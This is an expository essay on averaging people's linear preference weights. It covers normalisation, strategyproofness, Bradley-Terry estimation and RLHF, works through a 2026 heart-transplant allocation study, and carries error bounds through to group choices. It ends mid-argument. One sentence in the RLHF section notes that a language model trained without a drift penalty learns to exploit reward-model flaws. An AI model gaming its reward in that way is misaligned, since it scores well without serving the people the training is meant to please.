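# Averaging people's linear preference weights: utilitarian welfare, error bounds and the alternatives

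## Linear preferences, and what it means to add them up

Preference aggregation turns several people's preferences into a single ranking or objective that a group, or a machine acting for it, can use. It is the central problem of social choice theory, the study of collective decisions. In a fairly simple case, people all care about the same objectives and differ only in how much each one matters to them. A short list of numbers then describes each person's preferences, and an obvious way to form a group preference is to put the lists on a common scale and average them. Researchers have applied such averages to allocating donor hearts and to moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

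### Profiles, weights and linear utility

Suppose a town must choose between two bus timetables, and its residents care about the share of buses that run on time and the share of homes within a short walk of a stop. Under timetable A, 90% of buses are on time and 40% of homes are near a stop. Under timetable B, the figures are 50% and 80%. An *outcome profile* is a list of d numbers, each measuring how well an option does on one of d objectives. Here d is 2, A's profile is (0.9, 0.4) and B's is (0.5, 0.8). Higher numbers are better by convention, so an analyst reverses the sign of anything people want to keep low, such as cost.

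A *weight vector* is a list of d numbers saying how much a person cares about each objective. Ruth commutes by bus and has the weights (0.8, 0.2). Omar lives on the edge of town and has the weights (0.3, 0.7). A person's *linear utility* for an option is each objective's value times its weight, added up:

u(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … (one term for each objective)

For Ruth, A scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80 and B scores 0.56, so she prefers A. For Omar, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.71, so he prefers B.

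The formula assumes a fixed rate of exchange between objectives. For Ruth, one extra point of punctuality always makes up for four lost points of coverage, whether nearly every home has a stop nearby or hardly any does. Many people do not think like that. The formula is somewhat flexible, though, because the utility only has to be linear in the weights. Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, allow a fixed transformation of the objectives first. An analyst can, for example, divide coverage into bands and give each band its own weight, so that the first homes to get a stop count for more than the last. This means there are more weights to learn.

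In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) consider dropping linearity altogether and assuming only that a person's utility never falls when an objective improves. They prove that, even with two people, finding the outcome with the highest total utility can require communication that grows exponentially with the number of objectives. For this reason, they use linear utilities in the paper's heart transplant study.

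### Why adding needs a common scale

If Omar's weights double to (0.6, 1.4), his scores also double, to 1.10 for A and 1.42 for B, and he still prefers B. Multiplying his weights by any positive number leaves his preference between any two options unchanged, so we can infer the ratio between his weights, 3 to 7, from his choices, but not their overall size.

As long as Omar decides alone, this makes no difference. It matters as soon as the town averages his weights with Ruth's:

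| | Weights (punctuality, coverage) | Utility of A | Utility of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (0.8, 0.2) | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Omar | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Average of the two | (0.55, 0.45) | 0.675 | 0.635 |
| Omar, weights doubled | (0.6, 1.4) | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| Average after doubling | (0.7, 0.8) | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The town picks A in the first case and B in the second, although neither resident's preferences have changed. Adding the weight vectors therefore requires first fixing the size of each one, a step called *normalisation*. Zilberstein and colleagues use two versions. Sum-to-one scaling makes a person's weights add up to 1, as Ruth's and Omar's do in the first two rows. Unit-length scaling makes the squares of the weights add up to 1, which turns Ruth's vector into roughly (0.97, 0.24). Neither version changes her own choices, but the two can give her different amounts of influence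 over the group.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that sums of utility are meaningful only if a unit of Ruth's utility is comparable with a unit of Omar's. Adding a constant to one person's utility raises the total for every option by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same, but multiplying one person's utility can change the ranking. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that without any comparison between people, even when each person's utility is a proper numerical scale, no method of ranking three or more options can meet five conditions at once: accept every combination of utilities, always produce a complete and consistent ranking, follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's utilities for that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator. If people's utilities share a common unit, adding them up meets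 all five.

### Welfare, the mean rule and two tests

*Utilitarian welfare* is the sum of people's utilities or, equivalently for a fixed group, their average. The *mean rule* uses the arithmetic mean of the m people's normalised weight vectors as the group's weight vector.

With linear utilities, scoring an option separately for every person and averaging the scores gives the same result as averaging the weights first and scoring the option once, because each score is a weighted sum. In the table, 0.675 is both the average of 0.80 and 0.55 and the score of A under the mean weights (0.55, 0.45). So whichever available option scores best under the mean weights also has the highest utilitarian welfare, given how the utilities were elicited and scaled. This is very convenient in practice, because an optimiser that searches through thousands of possible policies needs a single objective, and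 it can use the mean weights without returning to the m individual weight vectors.

A group rule satisfies *Pareto*, a standard test, if the group prefers A to B whenever everyone in it does. The mean rule passes because an option that scores higher for every person also scores higher on average.

A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences. The mean rule is not strategyproof, even when each person's weights are scaled to sum to one. If Omar claims to care only about coverage and reports (0, 1), the mean weights become (0.4, 0.6), timetable B beats A by 0.68 to 0.60, and Omar gets the timetable he really prefers. The definition needs a small adjustment when people's answers are partly random. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, require that answering according to one's true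 weights does at least as well in expectation as answering according to any other weights, whatever the other people report.

### Learning weights from "A or B?"

Few people could say offhand that their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Comparing two concrete options is easier, and each choice narrows down the weights. Write Ruth's unknown weights as (p, 1 − p). She prefers timetable A to timetable B exactly when p is above 0.5, so her choice of A rules out half of the possible values. A second question might offer her (0.7, 0.2) against (0.5, 0.8). She takes the first, which is the right choice only if p is above 0.75, so two answers have narrowed p to between 0.75 and 1. If every question halved the remaining range, six answers would be enough to estimate p to within 0.01.

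The geometry is the same with more objectives. Each answer cuts the space of possible weight vectors along a flat surface and discards one side. Zilberstein and colleagues show that any method needs a number of questions at least proportional to d × log(1/ε), where ε is the remaining error, so extra precision takes fairly few additional questions. They also let people answer that two options are too close to call. Taken literally, that answer means the utilities are equal, so they introduce a margin δ to allow for human imprecision. An answer of "A" then means only that A is no more than δ worse than B, and "too close to call" means that their utilities are within δ of each other.

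How much a learner can infer from a person's answers depends on who picks the questions. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) separate two goals, predicting a person's answers to new questions and recovering the person's actual weights. When the pairs come from a fixed source that the learner cannot control, and people answer without error, a moderate number of answers is enough for prediction, but for a large class of sources it is not enough to recover the weights. In the bus example, for instance, if every pair depended only on whether p is above 0.5, a thousand answers from Ruth would let us predict her next one perfectly, but her p could still be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. When the learner can choose the pairs, both goals are achievable, even if the answers contain errors.

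The second goal is the one that matters for the mean rule. The rule adds Ruth's weights to Omar's, and the sum is different for p = 0.55 and p = 0.95, even though both values predict the same answers to those thousand questions.

An *error bound* concerns this second goal. It guarantees that the distance between a person's learned weight vector and the true one is at most some number ε. This is the straight-line distance, found by squaring the error in each weight, adding the squares and taking the square root. If Ruth's learned weights are (0.77, 0.23) instead of (0.8, 0.2), the distance is about 0.042, which is within a bound of 0.05. Zilberstein and colleagues show that the same bound applies to utilities when the outcome profile's length as a vector is 1, so the utility computed from the learned weights is off by at most ε.

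Their proof of the guarantee assumes that the person has a true linear weight vector and that every answer agrees with it. Participants in their heart study nearly met these assumptions. The learned weights exactly matched 75.8% of the participants' answers to new questions.

### Answers with an element of chance

Another way to deal with imperfect answers is to model them as random. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 and which often goes by the name Bradley-Terry-Luce or BTL, the chance that a person chooses A over B grows with the utility lead of A:

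P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)) / σ))

σ sets the amount of noise. When the lead is zero, each option has a one-half chance of being picked. Ruth's lead for timetable A is 0.24, so she picks A about 92% of the time with σ = 0.1, but only about 56% with σ = 1. As Li and Xu point out, a σ close to zero makes the choice certain, and a huge σ makes it a coin toss that carries no information about utility.

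A statistician estimates the weights by finding those that make the observed answers most probable. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe this as logistic regression, the standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the differences between the two profiles in each question.

The scale problem returns here because multiplying the weights and σ by the same number leaves every probability unchanged, so the answers fix the weights only relative to the noise. The usual convention is to set σ to 1 for everybody. This gives the fitted weights a definite size, but that size reflects how consistently a person answers, so a plain average gives more influence to someone who answers carefully than to someone who answers in a hurry. If Ruth's true σ is 0.1 and Omar's is 0.5, the fitted vectors approach (8, 2) and (0.6, 1.4), and their average is close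 to Ruth's preference.

If a person's answers are perfectly consistent, so that some weight vector agrees with all of them, making that vector longer always makes the answers more probable, and no finite best estimate exists. Analysts commonly respond by capping the weights or penalising large ones. Li and Xu observe that the size of the estimate in the affected direction then comes mainly from the strength of the penalty. They work out how many answers to a fixed questionnaire are enough for a finite estimate to exist with high probability, and how far from the truth it is then likely to be. Such a statistical error bound can occasionally fail, whereas a bound obtained by ruling out impossible weights is certain to hold if its assumptions do.

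### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known use of pairwise comparisons is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method for training AI systems, mainly language models, on human judgements. Liu and colleagues describe the usual sequence. Developers first train a language model to imitate good answers written by people. People then compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, normally under the Bradley-Terry assumption. Finally, developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting version. Without the penalty, the model tends to learn to produce answers that score highly because of flaws in the reward model.

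The reward is often a linear utility in the sense used above. The language model converts a question and its answer into a list of numbers (768 in the smallest version of GPT-2, 12,288 in GPT-3), and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The list serves as the outcome profile, although nobody chose its entries as objectives.

Standard practice fits one reward model to everyone's pooled answers, rather than learning each person's weights and averaging them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove that pooling can violate Pareto when the reward has to be linear. For some sets of options and people, the fitted reward ranks B above A although everyone prefers A. This can happen because one set of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, and fitting the pairs people disagree on can reverse the ranking of a pair they agree on. The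 theorem doesn't establish how common such cases are in practice. The mean rule cannot fail this way if each person's learned weights correctly capture that person's preference between A and B.

That proviso and the choice of scale raise two questions whenever someone averages weight vectors: what does the average maximise, and how wrong can it be?

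## The heart transplant study of 2026: one objective from 26 people's answers

Far more patients in the United States need a donor heart than can get one. The current rule for adults grades patients by medical urgency into six statuses, combines status with blood type and distance to form 68 priority tiers, and favours whoever has waited longest within a tier. The national transplant network is considering replacing this rule with *continuous distribution*, a points system that adds up weighted attributes of each patient. Lung transplants already use this system.

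Zilberstein and colleagues, three computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University and two heart surgery researchers at the Medical University of South Carolina, set out to learn what people want such a system to achieve. They estimated 26 people's preference weights, averaged them with the mean rule and trained an allocation policy to score as high as possible under the averaged weights. The first version of the paper, dated 1 September 2026, had 22 respondents. A revision in October had 26, and some of its results differ a good deal from those in the first version.

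### Questions about the whole system

Earlier studies often asked people to choose between patients. In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align With Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018) estimated weights from people's choices between pairs of patient profiles. They then used the weights in an algorithm for kidney exchange, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. In their simulations, changing the exact weights made little difference if the ranking of profiles stayed the same. The organisers of continuous distribution instead ask people to compare attributes, for example whether blood type or distance matters more if all else is equal.

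In *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives*, Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) criticise both kinds of question. A patient's attributes tend to go together, so it often makes little medical sense to vary one and hold the rest equal. And we can't infer from a respondent's choice between two patients what they think of the long-run results of a system making that choice thousands of times. Someone might pick the sicker patient every time and still dislike a system in which many hearts go to people who die soon after surgery.

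Their alternative is to ask people only what results they want from the system, and to let a computer work out the allocation rule that best delivers those results. John Dickerson and Tuomas Sandholm drew this distinction between ends and means in 2015 in *FutureMatch*, a framework for kidney exchange. Its input, according to *Better Matching Markets via Data and Optimization*, is a high-level objective such as maximising the survival of transplanted organs.

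Asking about results also gives an optimiser something to maximise, but it leaves out some moral views. Someone may believe that the sickest patient has a right to the next heart regardless of the overall statistics, and they can't express that by choosing between two lists of statistics. St. Laurent (2026), in *Top Things to Know*, a summary for the American Heart Association, describes "sickest first" as the principle that has historically guided heart allocation.

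Zilberstein and colleagues settled on six objectives with the help of clinical experts:

1. Life years gained per donor heart: how much longer recipients should live than if they had stayed on the waiting list, on average.
2. One-year waitlist survival: among patients who get no transplant, the share still alive a year after joining the list.
3. One-year transplant rate: the share of listed patients who get a heart within a year.
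4. Transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, meaning those from communities that score 80 or more on an index of economic distress.
5. Transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, who are hard to match because they have blood type O or antibodies against many donors.
6. Average distance that a heart travels, in miles. Less is better, because a heart lasts under four hours outside the body.

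### How about forty questions pin down six weights

Each question shows two hypothetical policies, with figures for all six objectives in ordinary units. The respondent picks one or answers that they are too close to call. Internally, the program converts each objective to a scale from 0 to 1 and reverses the sign of miles.

The program begins with a cutting phase of up to 30 questions. At the start, any six weights that are zero or more and add up to 1 are possible. The program finds a point in the middle of this region, which at first means equal weights, and builds two profiles that would tie under those weights. It picks the pair so that the answer will cut the region in the direction of greatest uncertainty. If the person chooses a profile, the program discards the weights on one side of the cut, and if they answer "too close to call", it keeps only a thin slice around the cut. It then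 finds the middle of what is left and asks again.

This works quickly at first but can stall, and nobody can predict how many questions it will need. If the remaining region is still too large after 30 questions, the program switches to a sieving phase, which Zilberstein and colleagues adapted from an algorithm by Cohen-Addad and colleagues.

The sieving phase relies on a convenient piece of geometry. Suppose weight vectors and outcome profiles both have length 1. Then the profile a person likes best is the one with the same numbers as their own weight vector. The bus commuter Ruth, whose weights are (0.97, 0.24) at this length, gives the profile (0.97, 0.24) a score of 1 and (0.8, 0.6) a score of only 0.92. To find her weights, it is enough to find her favourite profile. The program therefore lays out millions of candidate profiles, so densely that every possible weight vector has one within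 about 0.035, and narrows them down:

1. It discards every candidate that cannot beat the current favourite under any weights still possible after the cutting phase.
2. It draws a small random sample of the remaining candidates and asks the respondent to compare pairs until the sample is in order of preference.
3. It discards every other candidate that must be worse than the best one in the sample, given that order.
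4. It repeats the sampling and discarding until only a few candidates remain, and the respondent compares those directly.

Most of the saving comes from the inferences in step 3. If Ruth prefers (0.7, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.8), she must also prefer (0.6, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.7), because the second pair involves the same trade at half the size. With linear utility, one answer settles many questions the program never has to ask. In the exact version of the algorithm, each round removes at least half of the candidates on average.

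If every answer is correct, the final weight vector is within the target error of 0.05 of the true one, which corresponds to an angle of about three degrees. The expected number of questions is at most 30 plus a constant times

d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε))

For six objectives and an error of 0.05, this expression comes to about 930, before multiplying by a constant that the paper doesn't specify. The theoretical minimum grows with d × log(1/ε), which is about 18, also before multiplying by a constant. So the bound guarantees that the procedure will finish, but it is a poor guide to how long a real interview takes.

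Zilberstein and colleagues simulated each method on 20 randomly generated weight vectors per setting. Random questions had not reached the target error after 250 attempts. Sieving alone needed more than 100 questions for the finer targets and cutting alone needed up to about 50, while the combination needed fewer than either. An earlier method by Ge and colleagues was about as quick, but with noisy answers the combined method's error was 30% smaller, which is a main reason they chose it. Noise still reduced accuracy, and when each simulated comparison could be off by as much as 0.1, they report only that the error stayed below 0.35, seven times the target.

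### Why the mean weights maximise the average score

In the bus example, the average of the residents' scores equalled the score under their average weights. To see why this holds for any linear utilities, write wᵢⱼ for the weight that person i gives objective j, and xⱼ for how well option x does on that objective. Person i's score for x is

uᵢ(x) = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢ₆x₆

To get the average score of x, add up the scores of all m people and divide by m. Now collect the terms by objective. The terms that contain x₁ come to

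x₁ × (w₁₁ + w₂₁ + … + wₘ₁) / m

The fraction is the mean weight on the first objective, w̄₁. The other five objectives work the same way, so

average score of x = w̄₁x₁ + w̄₂x₂ + … + w̄₆x₆

The right-hand side is the score of x under the mean weight vector, so the same option comes out on top either way.

The regrouping works because everybody's score is a weighted sum of the same six numbers and the size of each person's weight vector stays fixed from one option to the next. The identity holds however much people disagree, and even if the learned weights are wrong. In that case, choosing by the mean weights maximises the average of the wrong scores, but if every person's weights are off by at most 0.05, so is the mean. Zilberstein and colleagues prove the identity for weight vectors of unit length and report the weights on the sum-to-one scale.

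With non-linear utilities, the identity can fail. Suppose a person's utility for a bus timetable is its punctuality raised to the power of one weight, multiplied by its coverage raised to the power of the other. One resident cares only about punctuality and another only about coverage:

| | Timetable C (0.9, 0.1) | Timetable D (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Resident with weights (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.4 |
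| Resident with weights (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Average of the two scores | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Score under the mean weights (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.4 |

C has the higher average score, but the mean weights select D. Taking the logarithm of each utility would make the formula linear in the weights without changing either resident's preferences, so the identity would hold again. But the town would then be maximising the sum of the logarithms, and D would win.

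### What the respondents answered

The team shared the survey with members of several academic communities. Twenty-six people finished it, answering 39.8 questions on average. In the September version, they answered between 26 and 74 questions each. Another 22 people gave up, after 8.3 questions on average. Of those who finished, 14 have a doctorate, 16 are 35 or younger, and 15 live in the Northeast of the United States.

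Each respondent then answered ten random questions, 260 in total, to test the linear model. The model predicted 197 of the answers correctly (75.8%). This rate rises to 91.2% if we also accept answers where the model scored the chosen policy at most 0.1 below the other, so most of the misses were fairly close. But a tolerance of 0.1 is generous, since the optimised policy beat a much simpler one by 0.09 in the September simulations.

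Some of the misses could be slips, and others could be signs of preferences that no set of weights can express, such as a minimum acceptable survival rate. Zilberstein and colleagues used language models to look for such preferences. Thirteen respondents had explained at least one of their choices in writing. The researchers used three models (two from OpenAI and a small one from Mistral) to predict these respondents' test answers from their earlier answers and explanations. In some runs, the input also included the linear model's prediction, which the language models could overrule. None of these methods did better than the linear model, which got 107 of 130 answers right, against 103 for the best alternative.

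That mildly supports the assumption of linearity. But the difference is only four answers, and the people who explained themselves were probably easier to predict than the rest, because the linear model's 82% on this subset is higher than its result for the whole group.

The mean weights in the September version were 0.39 for life years gained, 0.30 for waitlist survival and 0.13 for the one-year transplant rate. The transplant rate for socio-economically disadvantaged patients had a mean weight of 0.07, the rate for biologically disadvantaged patients 0.06, and distance 0.05. Respondents differed most over waitlist survival (standard deviation 0.20) and life years gained (0.16).

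### From the mean weights to a policy

An allocation policy has to place each heart as it arrives, without knowing which donors and patients will arrive later. To train one, Zilberstein and colleagues first used an optimiser with the full record of January to March 2019 to find the allocation that would have scored highest under the mean weights. They then trained a neural network to imitate those choices. For each waiting patient, the network calculates a correction, which the policy adds to the patient's predicted gain in life years. The patient with the highest total gets the heart.

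They tested the policy in a simulation of April to December 2019. For comparison they ran the current US rule, a greedy policy that always picks the patient with the largest predicted gain in life years, and a hindsight optimum that knows the future. The outcomes below are from the September version:

| | Current rule | Greedy | Optimised | Hindsight optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 4.53 | 10.21 | 12.91 | 12.85 |
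| One-year waitlist survival | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.6% | 88.0% |
| One-year transplant rate | 45.4% | 47.8% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Transplant rate, socio-economically disadvantaged | 58.8% | 60.8% | 60.4% | 65.8% |
| Transplant rate, biologically disadvantaged | 58.5% | 56.2% | 57.8% | 57.1% |
| Miles per heart | 610 | 745 | 603 | 353 |
| Score under the mean weights | 0.278 | 0.407 | 0.495 | 0.519 |
| Share of the optimum's score, September | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 1 |
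| Share of the optimum's score, October | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The greedy policy looks much better in October than in September, closing 77% of the gap between the current rule and the hindsight optimum. The simulated outcomes must have changed along with the weights, because with the September outcomes the policy would close at most 68% of the gap whatever the weights were.

The current rule's low score isn't surprising, since its designers put medical urgency first and the respondents put most weight on life years. The comparison is also biased towards the greedy and optimised policies. Both rely on life years predicted by statistical models fitted to patient records from 1987 to 2022, and the same predictions help to determine their scores. Errors in the predictions therefore tend to inflate the scores of these two policies, but not that of the current rule, which doesn't use the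 predictions.

### What the 0.95 measures

The figure of 0.95 depends partly on where the scales start. In the scoring formula, waitlist survival counts as zero at 50%. If it counted as zero at 0% and each percentage point kept its value, every policy's September score would rise by 0.30, and the current rule would go from 0.54 of the optimum to 0.71 even though it would allocate every heart the same way. The share of the gap between the current rule and the optimum that a policy closes doesn't depend on where the scales start. In October, the optimised policy closed 84% of that gap and greedy closed 77%.

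That is a modest gain over a policy that needs no survey. Anagnostides, Sollie and colleagues (2025) had already found, in *Policy Optimization for Dynamic Heart Transplant Allocation*, that a greedy policy like this did well in a simulator. Such a policy may do well because, in the September figures, nearly nine-tenths of the optimised policy's lead over the current rule comes from life years alone. Waitlist survival, the objective respondents disagreed about most, hardly varies from one policy to another.

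For the mean rule, the bigger limitation is that Zilberstein and colleagues trained the policy to score well under the mean weights and then evaluated it under those same weights. A result of 0.95 shows that their optimiser works. If they had trained and evaluated a policy on the median weights, or on one respondent's, they might have reported a similar figure.

The comparison with the other policies doesn't test the averaging either, because there was little disagreement to resolve. In the September results, the optimised policy beats the current rule on every objective except the transplant rate for biologically disadvantaged patients, where it is 0.7 percentage points behind. A respondent would prefer the current rule only if they put about a third or more of their weight on that objective, and the mean weight on it was 0.06. Greedy beats the optimised policy only on the transplant rate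 for socio-economically disadvantaged patients, by 0.4 percentage points. Every respondent would probably have ranked the optimised policy first of the three, so almost any sensible way of combining their preferences would have ranked it first too.

The study does not test whether the choice of rule matters here. That would require training a separate policy for each rule and seeing how every respondent scores the results. The study describes the mean as one of many possible methods and mentions fairness-aware and strategyproof rules as alternatives.

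### Judgements about a system and people's own welfare

Zilberstein and colleagues describe the mean rule as maximising utilitarian social welfare, which is correct in the mathematical sense. But utilitarians usually want to maximise how well people's lives go, and the respondents' utilities measure how much they approve of a policy. When Ruth compares bus timetables, she is thinking at least partly of her own commute, whereas the respondents in the heart study were judging a public system that most of them will never need. If the network adopted the optimised policy, the main benefits would go to patients, and the respondents would get a system they approve of.

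The economist John Harsanyi made one of the best-known modern arguments for averaging utilities, and he was concerned with welfare. De Vita's *Individual preferences and social justice* quotes him as defining social utility in terms of people's personal preferences. Harsanyi distinguished these from a person's impersonal preferences, which concern what would be good for society as a whole. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* quotes a 1955 passage in which he argues that a person's impersonal preferences, if rational, amount to a measure of social welfare equal to the mean of individuals' utilities.

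Harsanyi therefore averages over the people whose lives are at stake, and a single impartial judge can calculate this average. The heart study instead averages the weights of 26 judges. Each judge's weights are already an opinion about what is good for everyone, and Harsanyi's argument gives no reason to average such opinions.

The resulting objective isn't strictly utilitarian about patients either, because about 13% of the weight goes to transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups. Someone who cared only about total benefit to patients would give those rates no weight of their own.

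The difference also affects how much each person should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, in a vote between two options, total utility is highest when each vote counts in proportion to what the voter stands to gain or lose. A patient waiting for a heart should therefore count for far more than a healthy professor if the aim is to maximise welfare, but equal influence is a reasonable starting point if the aim is to combine judgements.

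De Vita distinguishes using preferences to assess how well off people are from using them as inputs to a political decision. The heart study fits the political use better. In that use, the mean rule works like a vote in which people can express how much each objective matters. That is a reasonable goal, but it makes the choice of voters crucial, and 26 people from academic communities have no particular claim to decide for the country.

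One could instead defend averaging as a way to cancel out individual errors of judgement. The classic result of this kind is Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter if each voter does better than chance and voters err independently. But people from a handful of academic communities may well make the same mistakes.

Recruiting people closer to the transplant system would improve representation but bring back self-interest. Anagnostides and colleagues point out that small rural transplant centres gain and urban centres lose when hearts can travel further, so staff at both have a reason to skew their answers about distance. Patients and their families have a reason to overstate the importance of whatever would move them up the list. An average of their answers would mix views about what is fair with views about what suits the respondent,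 and nobody could tell from the weights alone how much each had contributed.

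## How far the error bound reaches: from each person's weights to the group's decision

Zilberstein and colleagues guarantee that each respondent's learned weight vector is within ε = 0.05 of the true one when both have length 1. But the choice of policy depends on the mean of 26 vectors, and an error in the individual weights can grow or shrink as it carries through to the mean, the scores and the decision. The paper tracks the error as far as the scores, and the remaining steps need only short arguments.

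### An example with three residents

Suppose the town adds a third objective to its bus timetables, the share of passengers who get a seat. To keep the numbers simple, let Ruth now care only about punctuality and Omar only about coverage, while their neighbour Nadia cares about both. None of them minds standing. A program learns their weights from comparisons and mistakenly gives each of them a small weight on seats:

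| | True weights (punctuality, coverage, seats) | Learned weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | (1, 0, 0) | (0.999, 0, 0.050) | 0.05 |
| Omar | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.999, 0.050) | 0.05 |
| Nadia | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | (0.599, 0.799, 0.050) | 0.05 |
| Mean | (0.533, 0.600, 0) | (0.533, 0.599, 0.050) | 0.05 |

Each resident's vector has length 1, and each error is as large as the guarantee allows.

### From the weights to the scores

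Think of each error as an arrow from the true vector to the learned one. The error of the mean is then the average of the arrows. Arrows laid end to end can't reach further than their combined length (the triangle inequality), so for m people with errors e₁ to eₘ

length of (e₁ + … + eₘ) / m ≤ (length of e₁ + … + length of eₘ) / m ≤ ε

The learned mean is therefore at most ε away from the true mean, however many people there are. In the example, it is the full 0.05 away because all three arrows point in almost the same direction.

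A profile's score is a weighted sum, so the error in the score is the same sum with the errors in place of the weights. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits this sum to the product of the two vectors' lengths, so the score of a profile x is off by at most ε times the length of x. Zilberstein and colleagues state this for profiles of length 1, where the limit is ε. Their questions use only such profiles, but the profiles of real policies can be longer. On scales from 0 to 1, a policy that is perfect on all six objectives has a profile of length √6 (about 2.45), so its score could be off by up to 0.122. The optimised policy's profile in the October results has a length of about 1.33, so its score could be off by up to 0.066.

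### From the scores to the choice

The town now has two timetables to choose from:

| | Profile | True average score | Learned average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timetable E | (0.70, 0.60, 0.20) | 0.733 | 0.742 |
| Timetable F | (0.65, 0.60, 0.90) | 0.707 | 0.751 |

F looks better under the learned weights, so the town adopts it and loses 0.027 of true welfare per resident. The loss from choosing the option that looks best under the learned weights is called the *regret*.

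Adding up the possible errors in the two scores would give a limit on regret, but a needlessly high one, because errors in whatever the timetables have in common cancel out. Call the chosen profile x and the truly best one y. The true lead of y over x is its learned lead minus the weighted sum of the errors and the differences y − x. The learned lead can't be positive, since x had the best learned score. That leaves only the second part, and Cauchy-Schwarz limits it:

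regret ≤ ε × distance between x and y

E and F are 0.70 apart, so the town could have lost at most 0.035.

By a similar argument, one option's true lead over another is at least its learned lead minus ε times the distance between their profiles. The heart study scores policies with sum-to-one weights, and Zilberstein and colleagues note that switching scales can multiply the error bound by √d, which raises it to 0.122 here. In the October results, the profiles of the optimised policy and the current rule are 0.37 apart, so an error of 0.122 could change the lead by at most 0.046. The optimised policy leads by 0.133, so it still scores higher if the guarantee holds. The greedy policy's profile is only 0.11 from the optimised policy's, which allows a change of 0.013. The optimised policy leads by 0.011, so this calculation can't establish which of the two truly scores higher with these 26 people.

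Often an error does no harm. If F offered seats to 70% of passengers instead of 90%, E would have the better learned score (0.742 against 0.741), and the town would choose correctly with the same wrong weights. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, make this point about forecasts of costs, where a small error that changes the choice can do more harm than a large one that doesn't. From past cases they calculate an upper bound on regret that holds with a chosen probability. They then lower it by twice the chosen option's predicted lead over its closest competitor, so a large enough lead brings the bound to zero. But their method needs past cases in which the true costs are known, and nobody has such a record of a group's true weights.

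Small errors do less harm on average over many decisions than the worst case suggests. In *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026) prove that average regret is roughly proportional to the square of the error when the error is small. A small error changes the choice only in cases that are nearly tied. The share of such cases is proportional to the error, and so is the loss in each of them. Halving the error therefore cuts the average loss to a quarter. Their simulations with three simple sets of options closely match this. The theorem is about objective coefficients that vary from case to case, but the reasoning should also apply to a town that uses the same mean weights for hundreds of different timetable decisions. It is less reassuring for a transplant network that adopts one national policy and keeps it for years.

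### Why accurate weights carry over to new options

If regret is what matters, minimax regret methods can ask questions until it is low, without first estimating the weights. They look for the option whose largest possible regret, under any weights still consistent with the answers, is smallest. Zilberstein and colleagues decided against the usual form of this approach because low regret on one set of options doesn't generally mean low regret on another.

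Suppose an analyst believes the town cares almost entirely about seats and uses the weights (0.1, 0.1, 0.99). This year the only alternative to E is timetable G, with the profile (0.50, 0.40, 0.10). E is better on every objective, so the analyst recommends it and the regret is zero. Next year a bus company offers timetable H, with the profile (0.20, 0.30, 1.00). The analyst now recommends H, which has a true average score of 0.287 against 0.733 for E, so the regret is 0.45. The mean weights learned from the first table would still rank E first, and the regret from using them on any new set of timetables is at most 0.05 times the distance between the chosen option and the best one.

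Pairs like E and G are also useless for learning people's weights, because everyone who likes all the objectives gives the same answer. Ge and colleagues use such pairs as the counterexample in their proof that a learner who can't choose the questions may never recover the weights.

A regret bound implies accurate weights if it covers a rich enough set of options. Zilberstein and colleagues show that if every profile of length 1 is available, the regret from using a wrong weight vector is exactly half its squared distance from the true one. For these profiles, regret is at most 0.00125 exactly when the error is at most 0.05. *STARC* (2023), a framework for measuring the distance between reward functions, includes a related theorem for policies in general, that worst-case regret is low if and only if the distance, as the framework defines it, is small.

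This is a good reason to learn weights when the options will change, as they do in transplantation when medicine improves or the supply of donors shifts. But the weights only carry over to options that differ on the same objectives. The heart study's six objectives don't include cost, for example, so the weights can't show whether a better but much more expensive policy would be worth the money.

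### How disagreement magnifies an error in direction

The group's choice depends only on the direction of the mean vector. Disagreement makes that direction more sensitive to error, because the mean of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and the same error turns a short vector further than a long one. Ruth, Omar and Nadia's true mean has a length of 0.80, so an error of 0.05 leaves their learned mean 3.6 degrees off, while each resident's learned vector is 2.9 degrees off.

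For a general limit, let L be the length of the true mean. The tip of the learned mean lies somewhere in a ball of radius ε around the tip of the true one. The angle between the two vectors is largest when the learned vector just touches the ball, forming a right-angled triangle, so as long as L is larger than ε

sine of the angle ≤ ε / L

If no weight is negative, L can't get arbitrarily small, for two separate reasons.

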